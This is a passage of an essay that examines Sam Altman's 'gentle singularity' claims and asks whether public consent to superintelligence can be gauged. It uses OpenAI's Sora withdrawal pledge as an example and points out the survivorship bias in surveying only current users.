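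The farmer's opinion of our food is better evidence. As Altman notes, he would see that we have plenty to eat and "unimaginable luxuries". He already wanted food for his family, so modern life does well by a standard that existed long before it. Defenders of superintelligence could similarly argue that it would cure diseases people already want cured. They could not defend a loss of self-government this way, because much of today's public would consider it a harm.

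Altman does not claim that adaptation would make the transition legitimate. He criticises social media feeds for exploiting people's short-term preferences, wants AI systems to pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term", and calls for an early public discussion of the limits on their use. Still, his prediction offers reassurance to people who have not agreed to the transition, and he leads a company trying to bring it about. Even a sympathetic commentary, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads the essay as partly an attempt to persuade.

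Altman has proposed something closer to real ratification for a much smaller product, OpenAI's video app Sora. When it launched in September 2025, he wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would withdraw the app. Altman set this standard beforehand, and people can refuse by closing the app.

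The test still has weaknesses. Users cannot know what the six months would have been like without Sora, and the app may influence how they feel about it. The result also depends on who counts as a user. Suppose that 100 people try the app, 60 dislike its effect on them and leave, and 30 of the remaining 40 feel better off. A survey of current users would show 75 per cent approval, although only 30 per cent of those who tried the app were glad of it. Surveying the people who left would correct this, but people might be unable to opt out of a transition to superintelligence. A company could also promise to withdraw superintelligence if most people regretted it only if somebody could still switch it off.
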